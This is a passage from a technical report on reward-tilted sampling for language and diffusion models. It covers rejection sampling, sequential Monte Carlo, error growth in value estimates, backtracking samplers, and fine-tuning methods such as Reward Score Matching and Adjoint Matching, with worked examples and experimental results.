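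Liu and colleagues give the remaining tokens the value of the current prefix, as if adding them left the value unchanged. In the running example, suppose the text so far is A and the program scores only the top token, which is also A. Token B then gets a factor of h(A) = 2 instead of 6, so its probability is 0.33 instead of 0.6. A program that discards unscored tokens would never write AB. Top-k steering therefore works poorly when the reward depends on tokens that the base model rarely samples.

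For continuous images, the program can add σ²∇log ĥ to the drift if ĥ has a usable gradient. Otherwise it can use a method such as SVDD, which draws M candidates for the next step from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to ĥ. Uehara and colleagues describe this as value-based importance sampling. If SVDD chooses the first token of the running example using the exact h, it picks A with probability 0.583 when M = 2, 0.627 when M = 4 and 0.667 in the limit as M grows. Drawing more candidates removes only the error from having few of them and, as *D-DOIT* points out, can't correct a systematic error in the value.

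### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time. In the basic version that Madhow and colleagues describe, the sampler draws a next step s′ from the base model, accepts it with probability ĥ(s′)/c, and otherwise draws again. The constant c must be at least as large as every possible value of ĥ. The accepted steps then exactly follow the base distribution reweighted by ĥ, so the only remaining error is in ĥ.

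The average number of draws per step is c divided by the average of ĥ over the base model's next steps. In the running example with the exact h and c = 6, the first token takes four draws on average and the whole text takes eight. Most of these draws are wasted, because h is at most 2 for either first token. If c is 2 for the first token, then 6 after A or 1 after B, the whole text takes 3.7 draws on average.

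With a fixed bound, rejection sampling becomes impractical at low temperatures because c grows exponentially with 1/β. Madhow and colleagues instead learn bounds that adapt to the current state. These bounds may occasionally be too low, which saves draws but introduces some error, and a setting controls how often this may happen. In a two-dimensional test, the method matched the strength of ordinary rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries to the base model.

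Rejection sampling can also use noisy rollouts without bias. The program finishes each candidate once and accepts it with probability exp(r(x)/β)/c, where x is the finished text. With c = 6, it accepts A with average probability (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6)/6 = 1/3 and B with probability 1/6, so it picks A exactly two-thirds of the time. The noise adds no bias because the weight enters the acceptance probability directly, without a logarithm or division by a random sum.

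### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops N partial outputs, called particles, side by side. It copies the promising ones and drops the others, and it keeps weights that correct for errors in the intermediate values. Let q(s′ | s) be the distribution from which the program draws the next step, which may be the base model or a steered version of it. The algorithm is:

1. Start N particles at the empty prefix, each with weight W = 1. (For a diffusion model, the draw of starting noise counts as the first step.)
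2. Extend each particle from s to a new state s′ drawn from q(s′ | s).
3. Multiply its weight by [p_base(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s)] × [ĥ(s′) / ĥ(s)].
4. Compute the effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW². If it is below a threshold such as N/2, draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to W, and reset every weight to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are finished, using the true weight exp(r(x)/β) as ĥ for finished outputs. Then draw an output with probability proportional to W.

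The effective sample size is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies this scheme to language models, and Uehara and colleagues give the version for diffusion models.

The division by ĥ(s) in step 3 matters because SMC compares particles with different histories. SVDD can omit it because its candidates all extend the same partial output. Without it, SMC would give the text AB a weight of 2 × 6 = 12 instead of 6.

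With that division, the intermediate estimates cancel, just as the exact h-values did in the proof for text. Without resampling, a finished particle has weight

W(x) = [p_base(x) / q(x)] × exp(r(x)/β) / ĥ(s_0)

where s_0 is the empty prefix. The program draws x with probability q(x), so the weighted outputs are distributed in proportion to p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β), which is the tilted distribution. Resampling preserves this on average, because a particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. As N grows, the random fluctuations average out and the output distribution converges to the tilted one. This requires exact final rewards and weights that don't vary too wildly. Both q and ĥ must also be positive along every path to an output that the target contains.

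Even a badly wrong estimate passes this test. Suppose ĥ(A) = 1 and ĥ(B) = 2, the reverse of the true values, and q is the base model. If the program resamples after the first token, about one-third of the particles start with A and two-thirds with B. With very many particles, the second token gives:

| Output | Share of particles | Weight exp(r)/ĥ | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.267 | 1 | 0.267 |
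| AB | 0.067 | 6 | 0.400 |
| BA | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| BB | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The last column is the tilted distribution. Steering a single text with the same wrong values for the first token would produce AB only 20% of the time, and generating more texts would not correct this. With SMC, the bad estimate instead means that only one particle in 15 ends as AB, so a run with few particles may have none.

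Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, describe a similar correction for gradient steering in continuous time. The developer chooses an intermediate reward r_t that is zero at the start and equals the true reward at the end, such as t times the reward of the predicted clean image. Adding its gradient to the drift doesn't by itself sample from the tilted distribution. In their formula with β = 1, each particle's log-weight therefore grows at the rate

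b · ∇r_t + ∂_t r_t

where b is the velocity of the noise-free sampler. They prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as their number grows, under mild conditions.

The number of particles needed depends on how well q matches the target. If q is the exact steered rule and ĥ is exact, the factor in step 3 is always 1, so one particle is enough. If q matches the target poorly, a few particles get almost all the weight, and adding more helps little. *FluxLite* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for discrete diffusion. It changes the rates at which the model jumps between sequences, choosing them to make the weights vary less, and adjusts the weights to compensate exactly. On a small system with a known answer, this reduced the KL divergence from the target by a factor of up to 115 compared with a standard particle method.

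### How particles lose diversity

Each time SMC resamples, it deletes some particles and replaces them with copies of others. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one or two of the originals. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) calls the descendants of one initial particle a lineage and counts how many lineages survive. If a program resampled 16 equally weighted particles by independent draws, known as multinomial resampling, chance alone would eliminate more than a third of the lineages, leaving 10.3 on average.

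The effective sample size doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the weights. Resampling makes the weights equal, so the effective sample size returns to its maximum of 16 even if all the particles are copies of one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an existing particle method for diffusion language models ended with an average of 5.2 of its 16 lineages on one model and 1.1 on another. Some of the deleted lineages might have led to correct answers after a weak start. Uehara and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse at low temperatures, where one particle can hold almost all the weight.

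*VASR* (2026) traces the loss to multinomial resampling and uses systematic resampling instead. This method lays the normalised weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and selects particles at N evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. With 16 particles, one that holds half the weight gets exactly eight copies. Under multinomial resampling it would get eight on average, with a standard deviation of two.

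Ahmadi and colleagues go further and let the particles keep unequal weights after resampling, within a fixed ratio. They also raise very small weights to 1/N of the largest before resampling, so that a weak start is less likely to eliminate a lineage. With these changes, 10.0 lineages survived on the model that had previously kept 5.2. Raising the small weights shifts the target somewhat. With 16 particles, it could move up to 48% of the total weight, but in their runs it moved about a tenth of that.

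*Sampling for Quality* restores variety after resampling by proposing a change to each particle and accepting or rejecting it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which leaves the target distribution unchanged.

The loss is not always visible in the finished texts. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) measured the variety of word pairs in texts steered by toxicity. The particle methods scored 0.70 to 0.71, compared with 0.74 for best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of several independent outputs. According to the paper, later diffusion steps add enough randomness to make the copies diverge. But this measure tracks only wording, so differently worded texts may still descend from the same copy and share its early choices. For example, sixteen differently worded solutions to a mathematics problem can all contain the same mistake in the first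 line.

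## How errors in the value estimate grow during generation

A particle method can correct for a wrong value estimate because it weights many outputs by their final rewards. A program that steers one output at a time with an estimate ĥ lacks this correction, so the errors added at each step accumulate as the text gets longer.

The total variation distance is a convenient measure of the result. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no outputs in common.

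### A small error at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues study a model that writes H letters, each of them a, b or c with equal probability. The target is the base distribution conditioned on the text containing no c. After t letters without a c, h is the probability that the base model writes no c in the remaining H−t letters, which is (2/3)^(H−t). The exact steered rule then picks a and b with probability 1/2 each.

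Now suppose that ĥ equals h except after the letter a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 when ε = 0.1. The effect on one letter is tiny, but the surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only like √H. A normal approximation gives:

| Length H | Average surplus of a's | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
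|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 38 | 20 | 0.66 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least a constant times ε√H until it gets close to its maximum. To keep the distance fixed as texts get longer, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/√H. The KL divergence from the target grows in proportion to H, by about 0.0011 per letter. The error for a single text can be much larger. At H = 100, the text made only of a's is 105 times as probable as it should be.

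### Why the errors do not cancel

With the exact h-function, the intermediate values cancel. A sampler with an estimate divides by whatever number makes the next-token probabilities add up to one:

m(s) = Σ_a p_base(a | s) ĥ(sa)

The probability of a finished text x is then

p̂(x) = p_base(x) × ĥ(x)/m(s_0) × ĥ(s_1)/m(s_1) × … × ĥ(s_{H−1})/m(s_{H−1})

For the exact h-function, the averaging equation makes m(s) equal to h(s), so every factor after the first ratio is 1. In the three-letter example, the factor is 1.048 after an a and 0.952 after a b, and the product includes all of these factors.

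The factors also vanish for a wrong estimate if it is consistent, that is, if it satisfies the averaging equation. The sampler then draws exactly from the tilted distribution for a different reward, β log ĥ(x). Comparing this with the intended target gives

p̂(x) / p_tilt(x) = [ĥ(x)/h(x)] × [h(s_0)/ĥ(s_0)]

If ĥ is within a factor of 1 + ε of h at every prefix, each of the two ratios is within the same factor of 1, so no text's probability is wrong by more than a factor of (1 + ε)². For ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.21, and the total variation distance stays below 0.1 for texts of any length.

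A fine-tuned model always implies a consistent estimate, p_ft(s)/p_base(s), but the errors in that estimate can still grow during generation. The bound requires the ratio to be accurate for whole prefixes, and small mistakes in next-token probabilities multiply in that ratio. For example, a fine-tuned model that writes a with probability 0.524 and b otherwise has the same output distribution as the faulty sampler above. Its implied h-function is consistent, but after 100 a's it is 105 times too high relative to its starting value.

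Rohatgi and colleagues point out that training a network by regression does not ensure that its value estimates are consistent. Implicit estimates, which come from the probabilities of a trained model, are automatically consistent but may be harder to learn. They suggest this difference in consistency explains why implicit estimates seemed to steer single tokens better than explicit ones in earlier experiments.

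### A value that arrives one token late

Errors can also do damage even when they don't look random. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. Each 1 multiplies the text's weight by e, so the exact rule writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but it gives both candidates for the next token the same value, so steering leaves the base model unchanged. J is 0.5 at every length, compared with an optimum of 0.62. With 100 tokens, the output distribution and the target barely overlap.

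Delays like this are plausible because a complete segment of text is often easier to score than half of one. The late value is still useful, since it reveals a bad token one step after the sampler wrote it, but a sampler that only moves forwards cannot go back and replace it.

### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At a prefix s, it gives each possible move a weight:

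- adding token a has weight p_base(a | s) ĥ(sa);
- deleting the last token has weight ĥ(s).

The sampler then picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It cannot delete from the empty prefix or add to a finished text. In the version the theorems cover, it also stays where it is half the time.

Multiplying all the weights at s by p_base(s), the probability that a base-model text begins with s, doesn't change the probabilities of the moves from s. With the weights at every prefix scaled this way, the move from s to sa has weight p_base(sa) ĥ(sa), and so does the move back. Because the weights match in both directions, the share of time that the random walk spends at a prefix is, in the long run, proportional to the total weight of the moves from it.

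A finished text x has only one move, with weight p_base(x) ĥ(x). If the program sets ĥ(x) to the exact final weight exp(r(x)/β), finished texts appear in the proportions of the tilted distribution, even if the estimates for unfinished texts are wrong.

In the two-token example with reversed estimates, ĥ(A) = 1 and ĥ(B) = 2, while the exact values are 2 and 1. When it doesn't pause, the sampler moves from the empty prefix to B twice as often as to A, but it deletes B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. The total weights of AA, AB, BA and BB are 0.40, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.25, which are the products of base probability and reward weight. The walk spends a quarter of its time on finished texts and 40% of that time on AB, which matches the target distribution.

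The intermediate estimates do affect the running time. If ĥ is within a factor of 1 + ε of h everywhere, the walk gets within total variation distance δ of the target after about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If the walk stops on an unfinished text, the program has to run it again. These reruns raise the total to about H³ moves, but making the walk stay longer at finished texts brings it back to about H². For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for ordinary steering.

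Drawing whole texts from the base model until one meets the condition also gives the exact target, without ĥ. But in the three-letter example with H = 100, this takes about 4 × 10^17 texts on average.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk used rough counts of a problem's solutions to sample those solutions nearly uniformly at random. VGB uses an h-function in place of the count. Sequential Monte Carlo also tolerates wrong intermediate values, but according to Rohatgi and colleagues, it lacks guarantees for a finite amount of computation, and it is an open question whether it can match VGB's guarantees.

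### When the estimate is accurate only on average

An error bound at every prefix is hard for a trained network to meet, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second theorem under a weaker condition. At each length, the averages of ĥ/h and h/ĥ over prefixes drawn from the target distribution must both be at most 1 + ε. The program doesn't need the exact final rewards.

The conclusion is also weaker, because the theorem guarantees only that VGB covers the target distribution. Apart from a set of texts with total target probability δ, VGB produces each text with probability at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem allows a text outside that set to be about 58,000 times rarer than it is under the target. The number of moves grows like H⁵, although Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponent.

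Coverage is still useful for finding good answers. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the program can check it, drawing a number of samples proportional to H and keeping the best one gives nearly the target's average reward. Token-by-token steering does not provide this coverage in either of the examples above.

The condition cannot be relaxed much further. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that three more familiar error measures are insufficient:

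- **Ratio error averaged over base-model texts.** Suppose that the target puts half its probability on a single text, made of H/2 zeros and then a secret string of H/2 digits. An estimate that omits the secret has an average error of only 2^(−H/2), because the base model almost never writes the zeros. Yet no sampler that relies on this estimate can find the secret except by luck.
- **Absolute error in h.** If only one text in 2^H meets a condition, h is at most 2^(−H/2) throughout the first half of the text. An estimate of 0 there has a tiny absolute error and gives no direction at all.
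- **Mean squared error in the soft value.** This can be small over both base-model texts and target texts while the estimate is useless on an important branch. For any sampler without access to the true rewards, there is a case where texts with a quarter of the target's probability come out at least 2^(H−3) times too rarely.

Ordinary regression on the base model's completions limits the average error over base-model texts, so a low training error alone does not show that steering will work. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by collecting training prefixes from the steered model. An absolute error bound is enough if the developer knows Z and the bound is small relative to Z at every prefix. Adding this bound to ĥ then satisfies the condition of the second theorem.

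### Experiments with backtracking

The practical version of VGB returns the first finished text it reaches. This saves time but gives up the exact guarantee, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the output.

The first experiment used value networks trained for the three-letter task, with texts of 5 to 10 letters. VGB's outputs had a lower KL divergence from the target than those of token-by-token steering, and its advantage grew with length. With plenty of training data, the number of moves VGB made grew roughly as the square of the text length H.

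For a harder test, they trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, with mostly square ones. They then gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly, and trained value networks on 10,000 of its completions. No method had access to the true rewards, and each produced 3,000 completions:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
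|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates per token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. The last method draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It was the most accurate method in the table, but it kept returning the same few completions, so its samples were far from the target distribution.

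Token-by-token steering often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth of the 17 remaining tokens. The estimated value then fell quickly over the next few tokens, which gives the kind of late signal that backtracking needs.

Using exact final rewards, Rohatgi and colleagues compared the positions of opening brackets in the generated text with their positions under the target distribution. VGB had a smaller error than token-by-token steering on all 12 prefixes tested, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The version of VGB with momentum did no better than token-by-token steering on this measure, despite its high accuracy.

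The results on ordinary language models are more modest. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the target distribution of test-case lengths, but the methods were about equal in the types of object used and in variety. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the value network received only the features of the last token instead of an average over all tokens so far.

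In another test, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". Without steering, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Token-by-token steering in this test means masking forbidden tokens. VGB needed no trained values, only a rough guess at the chance of a violation per token, and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences as more coherent than those from masking. Both tests used a 500-million-parameter model and at most 32 new tokens, so they provide little evidence of how VGB performs on long reasoning problems.

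### Errors in the drift of a diffusion model

Gradient steering uses ĥ only through the slope of its logarithm. Let u = σ∇log h be the exact control and û = σ∇log ĥ the estimated one, and let both processes start from the same point. The derivation of the cost of a control carries over, with the difference û − u in place of u:

KL(P̂ ‖ P*) = ½ E_û[ ∫ |û − u|² dt ] = ½ E_û[ ∫ σ² |∇log ĥ − ∇log h|² dt ]

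where P̂ and P* are the distributions over whole paths under the estimated and the exact control. As before, β times this divergence is the shortfall from the best possible reward minus penalty.

For standard Brownian motion with reward 2x and β = 1, the exact drift is 2 throughout. If the estimate gives a drift of 2.5, the path divergence is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and the outputs follow N(2.5, 1) instead of N(2, 1), a total variation distance of 0.20. If the estimate gives 2.5 for the first half of the time and 1.5 for the second, the path divergence is again 0.125, but the outputs follow N(2, 1) exactly. The path divergence is only an upper limit on the divergence of the finished outputs.

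The number of steps matters less here than it does for text. Each step adds error in proportion to its length, so splitting the same process into twice as many steps does not double the total error if the control is equally accurate.

### Accurate values with wrong slopes

A small fluctuation in ĥ can have a steep slope. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* illustrates this with the function sin(nx)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows while its slope, cos(nx), keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

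Suppose the reward is zero everywhere, so h = 1 and no steering is needed, but log ĥ = sin(nx)/n. With n = 1,000, the estimate is within about 0.1% of the truth everywhere. The squared slope of log ĥ still averages about 1/2, so with σ = 1 the path divergence grows by about 0.25 per unit of time. Increasing n makes the estimate more accurate but leaves the divergence about the same. In this example, the steering changes direction so often that its effects would largely cancel in the output, but accurate values do not guarantee this in general.

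Ordinary regression doesn't control errors in the slopes, because its expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the mean squared error of the values, whatever the slopes are. Doob's matching adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the average squared slope of the network, so that an estimate close to the minimum of the new loss is close in both value and slope. The penalty also flattens the estimate a little. A large λ increases this bias, while a small one controls the slopes only weakly, so λ has to shrink slowly as the number of training samples n grows.

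With λ chosen this way, the paper proves that the mean squared error of ∇log ĥ falls at least as fast as n^(−2/(d+8)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 2 × 10^16 times as much in 100 dimensions. If the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions, the bound depends on the dimension of the subspace instead. The bound also gets worse as the noise approaches zero, so the sampler must stop slightly before the end.

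The paper extends the result to the outputs by adding up four sources of error: the learned guidance, the base model's score, the approximate starting distribution and the finite number of steps. It multiplies the guidance error by the ratio of the largest weight exp(r/β) to the smallest, because training measures this error on the base model's samples, while steered samples follow a different distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The theorem does not cover all-or-nothing conditions, because some of their weights are zero.

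The final guarantee is in Wasserstein distance. Reaching a squared distance of about ε takes on the order of ε^(−3(d+8)) training samples, so in two dimensions (d = 2) halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about a billion. That many samples is sufficient, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but a developer can't use the theorem to confirm that a particular image model has had enough data.

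### Guidance from rollouts

Estimating the slope from fresh rollouts avoids the dependence on dimension. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* analyses its method, DOIT, for conditioning on an event that the base model produces with probability at least ρ. With M rollouts per step, and with the estimated h in the denominator kept at or above M^(−1/6), the mean squared error of the guidance shrinks as M^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 64 times as many rollouts. The total variation bound contains the square root of this error, and halving that term takes 4,096 times as many.

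The theorem compares the output with real data that meet the condition, so it includes a term for the base model's own error, divided by ρ. If the base model is within 0.01 of the data in total variation and the event has probability 0.01, this term alone can reach 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Better guidance cannot reduce the term, but a model fine-tuned to the same tilted distribution would have the same error, so it is not a difference between steering and fine-tuning. Rare events also make rollouts less useful, because few of them reach the event.

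The guarantee applies to full simulated rollouts. The practical version of DOIT replaces them with predictions of the clean image, which cuts the time per image from 39.6 to 1.7 seconds on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The average aesthetic score was about the same, 6.73 with predictions and 6.71 with full rollouts, compared with 6.37 for the base model. The two versions could still sample different distributions.

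### Reweighting steps without a gradient

A sampler that accepts or rejects candidate steps uses only the values of ĥ, so wrong slopes do no direct harm. Madhow and colleagues bound its error for any chain of steps, whether the model writes text or denoises images. If r/β always lies between −B and B, then

total variation distance ≤ (e^{2B}/2) √( Σ_t e_t² )

where e_t² is the mean squared error of log ĥ at step t, averaged over the base model's states. With equal errors at every step, the bound grows like the square root of the number of steps, the same rate as in the three-letter example.

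With 100 steps and a typical error of 0.01 at each, the square root is 0.1. The bound is then 0.37 for B = 1 and about 20 for B = 3. The distance can never exceed 1, so a bound of 20 is uninformative. Halving the temperature doubles B, so the bound loosens quickly when the developer wants strong steering.

This result is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' proof that a small mean squared error is not enough. In their counterexample, β shrinks as the text gets longer, so B grows and the factor e^{2B} makes the bound useless. Regression on base-model samples gives a meaningful guarantee only when the rewards are modest relative to β.

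Madhow and colleagues' faster sampler uses learned acceptance bounds, which add a further error. When a candidate's value exceeds its bound, the sampler accepts it with probability 1, which favours it less than the exact rule would. In total, this error is at most the sum of the average errors at each step, so 100 steps with an average error of 0.001 each add at most 0.1.

In the two-dimensional test, the base model reached the rewarded region only about once in 1,000 samples. The fast sampler and ordinary rejection sampling both missed the exact tilted distribution because ĥ was wrong. Keeping the best of three outputs from the fast sampler brought the result close to the target, but this selection only favours higher rewards, so it would have overshot if ĥ had erred in the other direction.

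## Fine-tuning as learning the same correction in the weights

A fine-tuned model generates without a separate value estimate, so errors in ĥ cannot disturb its generation steps. Training still depends on the value, because the optimal weights must reproduce the base model's steps corrected by the exact h-function. Some methods learn V explicitly, but most infer it from the rewards of finished samples or from gradients of the reward. These signals are noisy or biased in much the same ways as the estimates used for steering.

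*Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces steering and fine-tuning to one calculation. Let d be a desired change in the finished image, such as the direction in which the reward rises fastest. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number in the output changes when the developer slightly changes each number under their control. If a change u carries a penalty of |u|²/(2γ), the best small change is γJᵀd. In steering, the developer changes the current noisy image, which affects one sample, while in fine-tuning they change the weights, which affects every later sample. The paper's two methods based on this calculation have different objectives, so their outputs need not match.

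### Reward Score Matching

The optimal diffusion model has a simple target. With the memoryless noise schedule, its score is the base score plus ∇log h, which equals ∇V/β. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many published fine-tuning methods are regressions onto estimates of this target. In this report's notation, the shared loss is the average of

C(t) ( |s_θ − (s_base + γ(t) ĝ/β)|² + D(t) |s_θ − s_old|² )

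where s_θ is the score of the model in training and ĝ is an estimate of ∇V. The second term keeps each update close to the previous version of the model, s_old. The methods differ in how they compute ĝ and in the weights C, D and γ at each noise level.

The list includes methods with different origins. DDPO and Flow-GRPO treat denoising as a series of decisions and reinforce the ones that led to high rewards. DRaFT differentiates the reward through the sampling steps, while ReFL differentiates it at a predicted clean image. Adjoint Matching comes from control theory.

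Only γ = 1 gives the exact target. Adjoint Matching and plain policy gradients with a KL penalty have γ = 1, while ReFL, DRaFT and several recent methods vary γ with the noise level. Varying γ changes the temperature during generation, so even a perfect fit would not in general give the tilted distribution.

### Two ways to estimate the value gradient

First-order estimators differentiate the reward. The ones that need the least compute score the predicted clean image, as many steering programs do. Their estimates vary little from sample to sample but, as in those programs, are badly biased early in generation. Two of the methods train a small extra network to correct this bias, but Lee and colleagues found its contribution negligible.

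Zeroth-order estimators use only the reward's value. The program adds random noise ξ at some step, finishes the image, and multiplies the final reward by ξ. Directions of noise that tend to precede high rewards then stand out in the average. In the notation of the earlier sections, the gradient estimate from one rollout is

r(X_1) ξ / (σ√δ)

Dividing by σ makes the estimate noisy late in generation, when σ is small. Under the memoryless schedule, σ is three times as large at t = 0.5 as at t = 0.9. For rewards of the same size, reaching the same accuracy therefore takes nine times as many rollouts at t = 0.9.

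Lee and colleagues call this estimator unbiased when it uses full rollouts. Strictly, it is unbiased for the gradient of the average future reward under the current model, whereas the soft value also subtracts the KL penalties of later steps.

A biased estimator can be a better choice than an unbiased one on a limited budget. On a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, Lee and colleagues found that looking only a few steps ahead could beat full rollouts, because it reduced random error by more than it added bias. Subtracting the average reward from each reward also reduced random error, with no downside.

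They then redesigned several existing methods. For GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions named in the prompt, they used more rollouts on the early steps, which determine the image's content. Their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an existing zeroth-order method. They took TempFlow-GRPO's progress from its published curve instead of rerunning it, so they could not compare how far the two models had moved from the base model.

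For first-order methods, they used the gradient at the finished image instead of the predicted clean image, and gave more weight to the early steps that older methods had underweighted. Rewards rose faster on both types of model they tested. The original designs had looked adequate on aesthetic scores, which depend less on those early steps, but did much worse on a reward that also measured whether the image matched the prompt.

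### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced Adjoint Matching in 2024. It learns the control u directly, where the fine-tuned model's drift is b + σu and b is the base drift. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current fine-tuned model several times with the memoryless noise schedule and store the paths.
2. For each path, set g_1 = ∇r(X_1)/β at the finished image. Then carry this gradient back to the start with g_{t−δ} = g_t + δ (∇b)ᵀ g_t, where ∇b is the Jacobian of the base drift at X_t.
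3. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of |u(X_t, t) − σ(t) g_t|² over the path, treating the paths and the values of g as fixed data.

The quantity g_t, which the paper calls the lean adjoint up to a sign, measures how r/β would change if something nudged the image at time t and the base model carried the nudge forward. Its connection with the h-function follows from differentiating h along each base-model path with the noise held fixed:

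∇h(x, t) = E_base[ exp(r(X_1)/β) g_t | X_t = x ]

Dividing by h turns the right-hand side into an average over tilted paths. So ∇log h is the average of g_t over paths from the optimal model, and the optimal control σ∇log h equals the average of its own target over those paths.

No other control does. Suppose that u equals its average target at every point. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that u is then also σ∇W/β, where W(x, t) is the reward minus penalty that u itself goes on to earn from x. For any control, W satisfies

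∂_t W + (b + σu) · ∇W + (σ²/2) ΔW − (β/2)|u|² = 0

Substituting u = σ∇W/β turns this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the optimal value, with the same final condition W(x, 1) = r(x). So W = V and u is the optimal control. The optimal control is therefore the only critical point, meaning the only control at which the training signal is zero. The proof allows u to be any suitable function, but training a real network can stop at a different control if the network's weights cannot express the remaining correction.

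In an example with Brownian motion, later rounds reduce the first round's error. Let the reward be −(x − y)²/2 with β = 1, so the exact drift is (y − x)/(2 − t). The base drift is zero, so g stays at y − X_1 along each path. In the first round, the paths come from the base model and the average target is y − x, which is twice the exact drift at t = 0. If the control fits its targets perfectly in each round, the multiplier on y − x at t = 0 is 1 in the first round, then 0.37, 0.53 and 0.49. The exact value is 0.5. A steering program that used one base-model rollout per step would keep the first round's error because it has no later rounds.

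The full adjoint from control theory contains extra terms involving the Jacobian of the control. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out saves computation and can reduce noise. An earlier regression method weighted paths like the base model's to imitate optimal ones, but the variance of its weights grows exponentially with the dimension, so it can't be used for images.

### What the image experiments measured

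Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow matching model, using 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts in each of three runs. The reward was the ImageReward score times a multiplier λ, which plays the role of 1/β. They gave each method roughly the same training time. With noise-free sampling, the results included:

| Method | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Human preference (HPSv2) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
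|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Full adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

DRaFT-1 differentiates the reward through the last sampling step only. It has no KL penalty, so the developer limits the fine-tuned model's drift from the base model by stopping training early. At λ = 12,500, Adjoint Matching scored slightly higher than DRaFT-1 on the two quality measures and kept more variety.

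None of these scores measures distance from the tilted distribution. At λ = 12,500, a difference of 0.001 in ImageReward should change the odds between two images by a factor of e^12.5, or about 270,000, relative to the base model, but the experiment doesn't test this.

More recent work has focused on speed. The deterministic version that Guo and colleagues published in 2026 gives up the exact tilted target, but they do measure how much of the base model's range remains, using a coverage score from 0 to 1. On FLUX.2-Klein, training through only the last step raised HPSv2 (on a different scale) from 0.290 to 0.413, while DRaFT-1 reached 0.458. Coverage was 0.376 for their method and 0.080 for DRaFT-1. Training through all 20 steps was much slower and reached an HPSv2 of only 0.382.

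### Policy gradients and the tilted distribution

Developers usually fine-tune language models with policy gradients. The model writes texts, and training raises the probability of those that did better than expected. For the objective J, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇J = E_q[ ( r(x) − β log(q(x)/p_base(x)) − c ) ∇log q(x) ]

where q is the model in training and c is any constant. Since J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p_tilt), following this gradient reduces the KL divergence from the model to the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues derive the same result for the paths of a diffusion model.

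The bracket contains the value implicitly, because its average over the model's own completions of a prefix is, up to a constant, the expected reward minus penalty when the current model continues from that prefix. PPO, a common algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict this quantity, while GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a 2026 paper, includes the penalties of later tokens in the calculation of how strongly to reinforce each token.

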